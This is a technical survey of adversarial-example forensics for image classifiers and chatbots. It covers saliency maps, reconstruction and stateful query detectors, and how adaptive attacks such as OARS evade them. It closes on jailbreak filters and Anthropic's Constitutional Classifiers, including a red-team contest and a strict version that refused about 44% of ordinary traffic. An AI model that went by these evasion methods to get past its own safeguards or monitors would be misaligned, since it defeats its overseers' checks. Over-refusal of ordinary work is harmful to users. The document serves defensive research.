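### What adversary saliency regions show

Gong and colleagues make saliency maps with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the values in one of the network's later layers. Each channel k of that layer has a value A at every position (i, j). Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight α, the average effect of its values on the logit for a chosen class c, and computes

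map(i, j) = max( 0, Σ α_k · A_k(i, j) ), summed over the channels k

Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −1 for class B. If their values are 4 and 1 at the eyes, the map there is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. If their values are 1 and 2 on the wall, the sum is −1.5, which becomes 0 in the map, so the map highlights the eyes.

In one example, an attack makes a network label a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, as a shower curtain. The map for "shower curtain" highlights the regions that support the wrong label. Gong and colleagues call these adversary saliency regions, describe them as the areas the adversary focused on, and propose using them to estimate the adversary's intent. Across the dataset, the maps from their denoiser overlapped with the true maps more than the maps from the other two denoisers did.

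This interpretation is too strong. PGD can change every pixel, and the attacker may not have chosen any region. The network's weights largely determine which regions support the wrong label. The map also can't independently reveal the target class, because the investigator has to choose a class before computing it, normally the one the model has just output. The investigator can see these regions without a reconstruction by running Grad-CAM on the altered image. The reconstruction is useful for comparison because it shows which regions mattered before the attack.

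The map can be incomplete even as an explanation of the error. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) criticises standard maps of this kind because they are computed from a single logit. If an attack lowers A's logit from 6 to 3 and raises B's from 4 to 4.5, the prediction changes to B mainly because A's logit fell. A map for B shows what supports its logit of 4.5, but not why A's logit fell.

The map also depends on how the owner trained the network. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why training on adversarial examples produces maps with fewer highlighted pixels. This training acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, and such a penalty pushes many of those values towards zero. A clearer map may therefore reflect the owner's training choices, and two networks can produce different maps for the same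 altered photograph.

As for purpose, the impostor and the security tester submit identical images, so they also get identical maps.

### Reading the target class from one image

An investigator who knows that an attack was targeted and successful can read the target class from the model's output. The output alone doesn't show whether the attack was targeted, because a successful untargeted attack also makes the model output an incorrect class.

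How the wrong class relates to the original picture gives some evidence. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) created PGD and Carlini-Wagner images to target selected classes on one network, then checked which wrong classes other networks gave them. Using seven networks, they collected 289,244 adversarial examples from 19,025 photographs. In 71% of cases, the wrong class was among the five that the fooled network had ranked most likely for the original photograph. About 85% of altered dog photographs were classified as another kind of dog.

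These figures allow a rough test of whether an attack was targeted. Suppose 71% of untargeted attacks produce a class from the classifier's top five for the original image, while a targeted attacker picks one of the 999 wrong classes at random. One of the top five is the correct class, so the targeted attacker has a 4/999, or 0.4%, chance of picking one of the others. An output within the top five is then more than 170 times as likely under an untargeted attack. An output outside the top five is only about 3.4 times as likely under a targeted one (99.6% divided by 29%), so even a bizarre mistake is modest evidence of a target. The test also requires a good reconstruction, since the investigator seldom has the original. Real attackers don't choose at random either, and an impostor might pick a customer who looks like the person in the photograph because that attack is easier.

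Knowing the attacker's method isn't enough to infer the goal either. Carlini and Wagner describe a procedure that runs a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeps the easiest. Someone who wants any wrong answer can use this procedure, so the use of a targeted method doesn't show that the attacker had a particular class in mind. An image aimed at B on a substitute network may also be classified as C by the bank's network, in which case the output differs from the class the attacker wanted.

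### Redrawing an image from its supposed class

One can also study a suspicious classification by redrawing the image as a member of the class the model chose. If a network classifies an altered 4 as a 9, the redrawn digit should look like a 9 and differ from the input. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed this as a detector in *DARCCC*, and Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) developed it further in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*.

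They use a capsule network, which outputs a list of numbers for each class instead of a single score. Taken together, the numbers show how strongly the network supports the class, and individually they describe how the object looks. The detector works as follows:

1. Classify the image and keep only the numbers for the winning class.
2. Redraw the image from those numbers with a second network.
3. Measure the L2 distance between the input and the redrawn image.
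4. Flag the input if the distance exceeds that of 95% of ordinary validation images.

On MNIST, the detector caught every successful attack by the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method or PGD. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, 2% of targeted and 19% of untargeted attempts fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

Qin and colleagues then designed an attack that alternates between fooling the classifier and reducing the redrawing error. The table gives results for the targeted version of this attack. The ordinary network redraws the image from its whole last hidden layer, without singling out the winning class.

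| Images | Capsule: fooled | Capsule: fooled and undetected | Ordinary: fooled | Ordinary: fooled and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.7% | 33.7% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.7% | 29.8% | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| SVHN | 82.0% | 79.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |

The capsule network's advantage is smallest on the photographed house numbers, at about 20 percentage points. A later attack reduced its advantage on clothing. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) targets the values that the capsules pass forward before the network combines them. In its Fashion-MNIST tests, this raised the share of untargeted PGD attacks that succeeded undetected from 78.2% to 86.1%.

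The diagnosis in the paper's title concerns the network more than the attacker. On the capsule network, attacks succeeded much more often between classes that look alike. Many of the undetected house-number images altered to be classified as "0" had also come to look like a 0. Qin and colleagues say a detector that accepts such an image is arguably behaving correctly, because people might read it as a 0 too. They base this on looking at randomly chosen examples. If they are right, the classifier's answer needs no special explanation, but someone still manipulated the image. A detector of tampering should then flag the image, even though a detector of classifier errors should not.

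The detector can also flag images that nobody has attacked. The capsule network misclassified 83.7% of digits overlaid with fog, and the detector caught essentially all of these errors. Qin and colleagues also doubt that the method suits ImageNet, because similar scenes can have very different pixels and the numbers representing one class would have to describe the whole background.

### Attacks on the explanation

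Testing whether a saliency map is wrong requires knowing the true cause of the error. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, ensured this by letting the attacker change only a square patch in one corner, covering 8.2% of the image, so any change in the answer had to come from the patch. With an ordinary targeted patch, 76.3% of the Grad-CAM map's total value fell inside it, so the map correctly showed where the attack was. They then added the map's value inside the patch to the attacker's loss. The new patches still produced the target class for 77.9% of images, down from almost 100%, but only 6.8% of the map's value fell inside them, less than the 8.2% expected from a uniform map.

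They caution that the same test doesn't work for perturbations that cover the whole image. Such a perturbation may change which regions matter, so a changed map could be accurate. This also limits what one can conclude from the maps of Gong and colleagues, whose attacks weren't confined to a known region.

An attacker can also choose the map. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, minimise

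L(x′, t) + λ · ‖ map(x′) − m ‖²

where t is the target class and m is the map the attacker wants. With full access to the classifier and the explanation method, the attack produced the target class at least 96% of the time on two networks and four kinds of map. The maps stayed close to those of the unaltered photographs. For one method, the average overlap with the original map was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for ordinary PGD. An analyst who looked for an odd map would have caught the PGD image but probably not this one.

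Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the explanation capturing only part of what the classifier does. They suggest using several kinds of map together, because attacks on one kind often failed on another. That helps only if the attacker doesn't target all of them, and attackers have already done this with combinations of detectors.

The explanation can be misleading even when the prediction is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier attacks in which a tiny perturbation leaves the model's output almost unchanged but substantially alters its Grad-CAM and gradient maps. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends this kind of attack to vision-language models. *DiffGradCAM* describes how whoever trains a model can make it produce misleading maps on ordinary images. An investigator using a model from an untrusted supplier would therefore also be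 relying on the supplier's honesty.

### Using explanations to flag inputs

Some detectors flag an input when the explanation for the model's answer is unusual. Gong and colleagues tried comparing the saliency map before and after denoising, with promising preliminary results. *Extending XReason* (2025) compares the features that determine the model's answer with those typical of the predicted class. Its score is the share of the determining features that are unfamiliar for the class or have values outside its usual range. If two of eight features don't fit, the score is 0.25. A feature that doesn't fit could come from an attack or from an unusual but legitimate input.

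A 2018 detector called AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) shows how much a detection rate can depend on the detector's settings. AmI strengthens the units of a face recognition network that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes and noses, and weakens the others. If the network's answer changes, AmI flags the image. The original paper reported detecting 97% of one kind of patch attack. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, detected only 19% with the default setting of β, a parameter the original paper hadn't defined. They matched the published figures exactly when they chose a different β for each attack.

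The original test contained no clean images, so it couldn't reveal false alarms. When Ma and Ye ran 6,705 images from a Carlini-Wagner attack with β = 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the network, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network had classified correctly. A detector that flags almost everything will catch almost every attack, but its explanation of a particular flag provides very little information.

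Certification can make an explanation harder to manipulate. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) applies to classifiers that combine votes from many random subsets of the input's features. If an attacker changes at most T features, the method guarantees that at least a certain number of them will be among the e features it reports as most important. For example, it might guarantee that a list of ten words includes at least two of the three that an attacker changed. An investigator would then know that the list contains changed words, but not which ones they are. The guarantee also depends on the limit T, so it is of little use against an attack like PGD that slightly changes every pixel.

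## Inferring the target class from a sequence of queries

From a single altered photograph, a defender can tell which wrong class the model chose, but not whether the attacker was aiming for it. An attacker who can't see inside the model usually has to send it hundreds or thousands of other photographs first. A defender who stores these can see which class the search is moving toward, sometimes long before the model gives a wrong answer.

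### Why black-box attacks need many similar queries

Without a copy of the bank's model, the impostor has to estimate the gradient by sending the system slightly different photographs and comparing the probabilities it returns. Suppose the system gives a photograph of A a probability of 0.0500 for B. The impostor should continue in the same direction if a small change raises that probability to 0.0502, and reverse direction if the change lowers it to 0.0498.

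NES, a widely used black-box attack, makes these changes with random noise. (The name comes from "natural evolution strategies", a method for optimising without gradients.) Around a central image x, it sends n noisy copies and computes

estimated gradient = 1/(σn) · Σ f_B(x + σuⱼ) · uⱼ

Here uⱼ is the noise in copy j, σ sets its strength, and f_B is the probability the system returns for B. Noise patterns that raise this probability get more weight than patterns that lower it, so the sum tends to point towards B. The attacker takes one PGD step in that direction, which gives a new central image, and repeats the process with fresh noise. The estimate is accurate only if the copies stay close to the central image, so the attacker sends long runs of nearly identical images.

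Some systems return only the predicted class. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes how targeted attacks work against them. The attacker starts from a photograph of B and gradually changes it into the photograph of A, while keeping the system's output at B. The label-only version of NES estimates B's probability from the share of slightly altered copies of the image that the system labels B. The Boundary attack, which is also label-only, doesn't use gradients. It alternates small steps towards A's photograph with random sideways steps, and keeps only those that leave the output at B.

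The target is easier to infer in label-only attacks, because the first image shows B and the system keeps returning the label B. This doesn't prove that the attacker has a target, since an untargeted attacker can start from any misclassified image. When the system reports probabilities, the attacker can start from A's photograph instead, and the system returns A until the attack succeeds.

### Stateful detection

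Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed comparing each query with earlier ones, which they call stateful detection. Their detector works separately on each account:

1. Convert every query into a list of 256 numbers, using a network trained to give similar lists for pictures that look alike, and store the list.
2. For each new query, find the 50 most similar stored queries and average their distances from it.
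3. If the average is below a threshold, cancel the account and clear its history.

They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if the images arrived in random order. Since an attacker can open a new account each time one is cancelled, they measured how many detections an attack triggers before it succeeds, which is also the number of accounts the attacker needs.

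They also tested "query blinding", in which the attacker transforms each query so that it looks different to the detector but probably keeps its class. The table gives results for unmodified attacks, two kinds of blinding, and an attack that trains a substitute model on widely spaced queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
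| Boundary, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES with a trained blinding network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Substitute model, untargeted | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

In the first three rows, the detector flagged about every 51st query, the highest rate possible because it needs 50 stored queries for comparison. The trained blinding network increased the gap between flags to about 138 queries. Unmodified NES needs so many queries mainly because it sends 50 copies to estimate each probability, while the blinded versions send two.

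The detector makes an attack more expensive but not impossible. An attacker who knew exactly when the next detection was due could first send unrelated queries to push the old ones out of the history. Chen and colleagues estimate that if the system stored the last 10,000 queries per account, the best blinded attack would cost about $1,500 at Google's prices at the time, compared with about $20 for an attack on an undefended system.

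Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that new accounts cost the attacker almost nothing. Their detector compares every query with those from all accounts, and it rejects suspicious queries instead of cancelling accounts. To make this fast enough, Blacklight gives each image a short fingerprint:

1. Round every colour value, from 0 to 255, down to a multiple of 50.
2. Write the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 windows.
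3. Convert each window into a number with a one-way hash function and a secret random value. Identical windows give identical numbers, but any difference gives an unrelated one.
4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with an earlier one. Rounding removes a change in a pixel value from 103 to 110. It doesn't remove a change from 99 to 101, but that alters at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprint will usually stay the same or lose one number.

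Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four sets of images, and Blacklight detected every attempt. It usually needed two to seven queries, although the Boundary attack took 19 to 48 on average. When Blacklight rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An attacker could continue each day after the fingerprint store resets, but the fastest attack would take 1,092 days this way.

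Neither method detects an image computed entirely on a substitute model, because the attacker sends only the finished image.

### How rejections help the attacker

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) broke both detectors and two others in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), works because rejections also give the attacker information. The attacker first sends test queries to find out how different two images must be for the system to answer both. For example, the system might reject copies with noise of 2 and 4 brightness levels but answer one with noise of 8. The attacker then adjusts the noise and step sizes of an ordinary black-box attack accordingly. If the system still rejects a query, the attacker tries another drawn at random.

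Feng and colleagues added OARS to six existing attacks. Attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time against the best earlier defence. With OARS, the best attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of the four detectors, which stayed active throughout. This held on several datasets and took a practical number of queries.

Chen and colleagues had calculated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits from each cancelled account, too little to copy the network that measures similarity. But OARS only has to find a level of noise that gets past the detector, so it doesn't need a copy.

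The defender could respond by flagging less similar queries, but this would cause more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar et al., 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors and analyses how the trade-off affects an attack's progress.

### Class probabilities over time

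Similar queries can also be innocent. A fixed camera might send hundreds of nearly identical frames, and a detector that checks only similarity will flag them. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore add a second check based on soft labels, another name for class probabilities. (This is not the Lee who proposed the Mahalanobis score.)

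Lee and colleagues' method first uses a looser form of fingerprinting to collect groups of at least 15 similar queries. It then takes the class that the model gave the first query and lists that class's probability for every query in the group, in order of arrival. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probabilities should follow a trend. Lee and colleagues expect the probabilities for camera frames to vary without a trend.

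A simple way to measure this is the correlation between neighbouring values:

r = Σ (pₜ − p̄)(pₜ₊₁ − p̄) / Σ (pₜ − p̄)²

where pₜ is the probability for query t and p̄ is the average. If the probabilities fall steadily from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, r is 0.4. If the same values arrive in the order 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, r is 0. The method uses the Ljung–Box test, which combines such correlations for several gaps between queries. It flags the group if correlations this strong would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

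Lee and colleagues tested the method on sequences of 50 queries. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones, which included camera stills and noisy copies of a single photograph. Blacklight, with its default settings, flagged almost every camera sequence. When the researchers tuned Blacklight to avoid these false alarms, it caught only 53 of the 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

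In a harder test, the researchers hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 7,000 ordinary images. On ImageNet, the method found essentially all the attack queries, with a false positive rate that averaged 6% over five attacks and reached 9% for the Boundary attack. The paper defines this rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so with 50 attack queries, 6% would mean about three false flags. Under the usual definition, the share of harmless queries that were flagged, it would mean 420. The researchers also shuffled the camera stills in this test, which would remove any trend over time that a real camera might record, such as fading daylight.

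Lee and colleagues acknowledge that OARS still produces adversarial examples against their method, but think these are too noisy to serve the attack's purpose. Their results table lists a success rate of 0% within 50,000 queries, which is consistent with this if they didn't count the noisy examples as successes. The noise may not matter to an impostor if no person looks at the photograph.

The test of OARS was also fairly mild. It covered two attacks, one of which takes 30,000 to 35,000 queries even without a defence, and only the similarity check. OARS never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and succeeded at most 55% of the time on ImageNet. These rates are far below those Feng and colleagues reported, so this version of OARS may have been weaker. An attacker who knew about the second check could also try to hide the trend, for instance by sending the noisy copies around each centre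 in a random order.

The second check tracks only the probability of the starting class, so it can show that someone is moving a photograph away from A, but not which person they are moving it towards.

### How AdvMind infers the target

AdvMind, the system of Pang and colleagues, tries to identify the target class while the attack is still under way. It assumes that the attacker estimates gradients from the reported probabilities, as NES does, and that the defender can compute the model's true gradients. It works as follows:

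1. Group an account's queries into rounds, each consisting of the noisy copies around one central image.
2. Estimate the central image of each round.
3. Subtract each centre from the next to get the attacker's movement.
4. For every class, compute the direction in which the loss for that class falls fastest, and measure how closely the movement follows it.
5. Convert these measurements into a probability for each class and combine them over the rounds.

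Queries can be grouped by round because the noise is much smaller than the steps between rounds. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 and each step changed a pixel by 0.01, so the queries from each round formed a separate cluster. An attacker could make the clusters overlap by making the noise as large as the steps, but the researchers calculate that this would raise the upper limit on the attack's error about tenfold.

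For the second step, AdvMind could simply average the queries in a round, but an attacker can spoil the average with fake queries. Suppose one pixel has values of 0.498, 0.500, 0.501 and 0.503 in the genuine queries and 0.900 in a fake one. The average is 0.580, far from any genuine value. AdvMind instead starts from the median, m, and makes one correction:

centre = m + (s / 0.4132) · mean of ψ( (xᵢ − m) / s ), with ψ(z) = (eᶻ − 1) / (eᶻ + 1)

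The scale s is the median distance of the values from m. Because ψ never exceeds 1, a fake query can't shift the estimate far, however extreme its value. Here m is 0.501 and s is 0.002. The fake value contributes 1 to the sum, the genuine values together contribute −0.42, and the estimate is about 0.5016.

To compare the movement d with the direction v for a class, AdvMind uses the cosine of the angle between them:

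cos(d, v) = d · v / (‖d‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose an image has two pixels and its centre moves from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.51, 0.49). The movement is (0.01, −0.01). If the loss for B falls fastest along (2, −2) and the loss for C along (7, 1), the cosines are 1.0 for B and 0.6 for C. (The algorithm as printed in the paper uses the gradient of the loss without a minus sign. Taken literally, it would give the true target the lowest score.)

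The softmax function turns the cosines into probabilities. With B and C as the only candidates, B gets

e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.6) = 0.60

If the cosines stay the same, multiplying the results over the rounds and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives B a probability of 0.69 after two rounds and 0.77 after three. AdvMind reports a target once its probability reaches 0.6, which B does in the second round after falling just short in the first.

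These values rank the candidates, but they aren't measured chances of being right. They also depend heavily on the number of classes. If the bank had 50 customers, with a cosine of 1 for B and 0 for everyone else, B would lead from the first round, but its probability would be only 0.29 after three rounds and wouldn't pass 0.6 until the fifth.

### Altered answers that expose the target

The attacker's estimate of the gradient is inaccurate, and the directions for different classes can be similar. AdvMind can reduce both problems by changing the probabilities it reports. For a query xᵢ near the estimated centre x̃, it reports

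f(x̃) + G · (xᵢ − x̃), with G = (1 − μ) · g + μ · M

Here g contains the model's true gradient for each class, M is an artificial pattern, and μ sets how much of the pattern to mix in. Because the reported values change linearly around the centre, the attacker gets a less noisy estimate of the direction and follows it more closely.

The pattern M assigns different pixels to each class. With three classes, it might assign the first pixel to A, the second to B, the third to C, the fourth to A again, and so on. If μ is 0.1, raising the second pixel by 0.001 adds 0.0001 to the reported probability for B through the pattern, and nothing to those for A or C. A customer would hardly notice this change, but the attacker divides it by the size of the noise and gets a slope of 0.1. The attacker will then tend to brighten the pixels assigned to the target class.

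A larger μ makes the target easier to identify and the attack less likely to succeed, but it also makes the answers less useful to the attacker, who may stop relying on them. Pang and colleagues therefore recommend a small value, and used 0.1 or 0.3. The method presumably works best when the attacker sends each round as a batch, because the system must estimate the centre before it can answer.

Li and colleagues also considered giving attackers misleading answers, perhaps to help identify them, but decided against it. They thought it would take much more computation and might accidentally give an attacker a useful answer. Blacklight instead rejects queries, which can make it harder for a defender to learn the target. If a system stops answering after a few queries, the attacker has no responses to guide further ones, so the defender may never see the several rounds that AdvMind needs.

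### Accuracy and fake queries

Pang and colleagues tested AdvMind on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), images of seven kinds of skin lesion, and faces of 50 people. They used three attacks: NES, a related method called signSGD, and HessAware, which also estimates how the gradient changes around the centre. HessAware takes too much computation on large images, so they ran it only on the two CIFAR sets. Each attack had ten rounds of 100 queries.

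In the experiments, AdvMind won a trial if it confidently identified the right target class before the attack succeeded. The attacker won if the attack succeeded first, and any other outcome was a draw. The simplest version of AdvMind, which averages the queries and returns unaltered answers, won about half of the trials by the tenth round on the CIFAR sets and about 90% on the skin images and faces. When half of the queries were fake, its win rate dropped by about 10 percentage points on the CIFAR sets and about 30 on the skin images and faces.

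The full version, with the robust estimate of the centre and altered answers, did much better. In most settings, it identified the target with about 75% accuracy by the third round, even when half the queries were fake. Random guessing among the wrong classes would be right 17% of the time on the skin images, 11% on CIFAR-10, 2% on the faces and 1% on CIFAR-100. The attacker won almost no games, partly because 1,000 queries are often too few for an attack to succeed. In the Blacklight tests, the median NES attack on CIFAR-10 took 1,961 queries even when it could use the reported probabilities.

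On CIFAR-10, AdvMind's accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, once 60% of the queries were fake. Its robust estimate relies on most queries being genuine, because otherwise the median can land among the fakes.

The attack's success rate was also around 0 at that point. Pang and colleagues conclude that the attacker has to choose between hiding the target and completing the attack. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because it kept the total at 100 queries per round, so adding fake queries left fewer genuine ones. An attacker willing to send more queries could send 100 genuine ones and 150 fakes, which would also make 60% of them fake.

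A shortage of genuine queries doesn't fully explain the failed attacks either. In another CIFAR-10 test, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time with only 20 queries per round, half of them fake. The attacks may fail because fake queries make AdvMind misestimate the centre, so its altered answers describe the wrong part of the image space. If so, an attacker might be able to hide the target with fewer failed attacks when the defender watches without altering the answers.

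Pang and colleagues also assume a single attacker and note that several people working together would require an extension to the method. An impostor who spread each round over many accounts would cause a similar problem unless the bank could link the accounts.

They also assume that the attack has a target. AdvMind has no "untargeted" output, so it might return whichever class the photograph drifted towards if the attacker only wanted to stop the system from recognising A. The candidates are the model's own classes, which the bank knows in advance. Like the stateful detectors, AdvMind can't infer anything from an attack computed on a substitute model, since there is no sequence of gradient estimates to observe.

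When these assumptions hold, the result could be useful before any harm occurs. If AdvMind identified B as the target, the bank could add an extra check to B's account.

### Honeypot trapdoors

A defender can also influence the attacker's search by changing the classifier. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) introduced the honeypot detector that Bryniarski and colleagues later evaded. During training, the defender plants a "trapdoor" by adding a secret pattern to some images and labelling them B, so the classifier learns to associate the pattern with B. An attack that searches for the easiest way to reach B will tend to find this shortcut, and the classifier's internal values for the resulting image will then resemble those the pattern produces.

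The defender can plant trapdoors for several classes. If each class has its own pattern, a match with B's pattern suggests that the search led towards B. The match adds little once the attack has succeeded, because the system has already output B. It would be more informative during an attack, if photographs that the system still assigned to A were already beginning to resemble B's pattern. However, the paper proposes trapdoors for detecting attacks, and using them to infer the target would need separate tests.

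An attacker who avoids the trapdoors also leaves none of this evidence. Before publication, the designers worked with an outside researcher on attacks aimed at weaknesses in the trapdoors, and they report that these attacks weakened the defence.

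## Evidence of intent in deployed systems

AdvMind and the stateful detectors use only the queries and the model's answers. Security staff who investigate real attacks often also have outside evidence, such as an account's history or a page's web address. They can sometimes use it to establish an attacker's purpose without knowing whether the attacker tried to fool a model.

### Phishing pages in a commercial detector's queue

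In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) investigated whether real attackers use the methods in the research literature. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its working deep learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website so that visitors will enter passwords or other private data.

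Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how such a detector works at a security company they call Sigma:

1. Compare the page with stored pages of well-known brands, such as PayPal. If it is identical to one of them, treat it as genuine.
2. Otherwise, compute for every brand a confidence that the page is imitating it, and keep the highest value.
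3. If that value is high, block the page as phishing. If it is low, treat the page as the harmless site of some unknown brand.
4. If the value is in between, show the page to users but put it in a queue for a human analyst.

In July 2022 alone, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to review by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* includes screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. According to *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), the tricks on these pages included blurry logos and added background patterns. Such tricks are decades old, and nothing on the pages indicated that the attackers had computed gradients.

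The lack of signs of gradient use in this sample is weak evidence about attackers in general. If the company's queue works like Sigma's, a page that completely evades the detector gets a low score and never reaches an analyst, so the sample leaves out the most successful attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients, so they call for more forensic research on adversarial examples.

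### Why the purpose was clear

An analyst who finds a copy of PayPal's login form at an address that doesn't belong to PayPal has little doubt that the page is for phishing. It is much harder to tell whether the phisher blurred the logo to get past the detector or just copied a poor image. The last of the five questions a defender may ask about a suspicious input, about purpose, was therefore easier to answer here than the first, about manipulation.

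Simulated phishing is an exception, similar to the bank's security tester. Draganovic and colleagues cite an industry survey in which more than half of the companies that train staff to recognise phishing use simulations. A simulated page can have the same false login form as a real phishing page, so to tell them apart the analyst has to find out who set up the page and whether an employer ordered it.

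The phisher's purpose also limits which changes are worth making, because a page that gets past the detector still has to deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages from Sigma's queue to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others as phishing.

Yuan and colleagues tested 470 people who knew they were looking for phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with genuine ones. The other half saw genuine pages, phishing pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and some of the 100 real evasive pages. The real evasive pages were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing. Of the researchers' four alterations, only added typing errors made a page noticeably easier to recognise. The real evasive pages came from a different source and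 were several years newer than the ordinary ones, so the evasive tricks may not explain why they were easier to recognise.

Two other cases from Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that real attackers leave different traces from laboratory ones. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and the first ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, stop most attacks. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may get no feedback. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Many black-box attacks on images need thousands of queries, so attackers with this kind of expertise leave fewer queries for stateful detection to examine.

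Newer field data are scarce. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection systems, cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues to repeat that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It reports no new incidents. It also notes that outsiders normally can't see the model's gradients or send it test queries, which is a reason to expect few such attacks.

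### Odd text and restricted requests

Senders often state what they want in a message to a chatbot, which they don't do in a photograph of A altered to pass as B. A chatbot's defender can therefore look for dangerous requests as well as signs of manipulation. The manipulation is usually a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the model's developers trained it to refuse.

In 2023, several groups proposed filters that look for odd text. Some automated jailbreaks at the time added strings of characters that no person would write, and a language model gives such strings a very low probability. The filter measures this as perplexity. If pᵢ is the probability the model gives to word i after seeing the words before it, and N is the number of words, then

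perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

The filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 3.2, while four words that each have a probability of 0.001 have a perplexity of 1,000.

Perplexity works like the density scores for images and has the same weakness. A plain-English request for help with a poisoning has low perplexity, while a harmless list of part numbers may have very high perplexity.

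A content classifier instead judges what the user is asking for. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

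Anthropic's researchers had a language model write many example requests and answers for each category, then varied them by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's input. The other rescores the answer after every word or part of a word, and stops it as soon as the score passes a threshold.

### How Anthropic tested its classifiers

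For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to compete for prizes of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of ten restricted questions. A language model graded each answer by how much of the detail in an unguarded model's answers it contained.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, but nine reached that level on more than six questions. Many of the best results came from exploiting weaknesses in the grading more than weaknesses in the classifiers, so these nine reports may overstate how much useful information the participants extracted.

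This version was far too strict to use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with a constitution about chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested. The contest's participants spent their 4,720 hours attacking the stricter version, not this one.

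Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in further tests that attackers could get past classifiers that judged inputs and outputs separately. Their successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it.

Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the final version starts with a linear probe. The probe computes a weighted sum of the values inside Claude while it writes its answer, much as some image detectors use a network's internal values. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

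score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the score is 0.65, so a strongly positive logit from the probe can outweigh a mildly negative one from the classifier.

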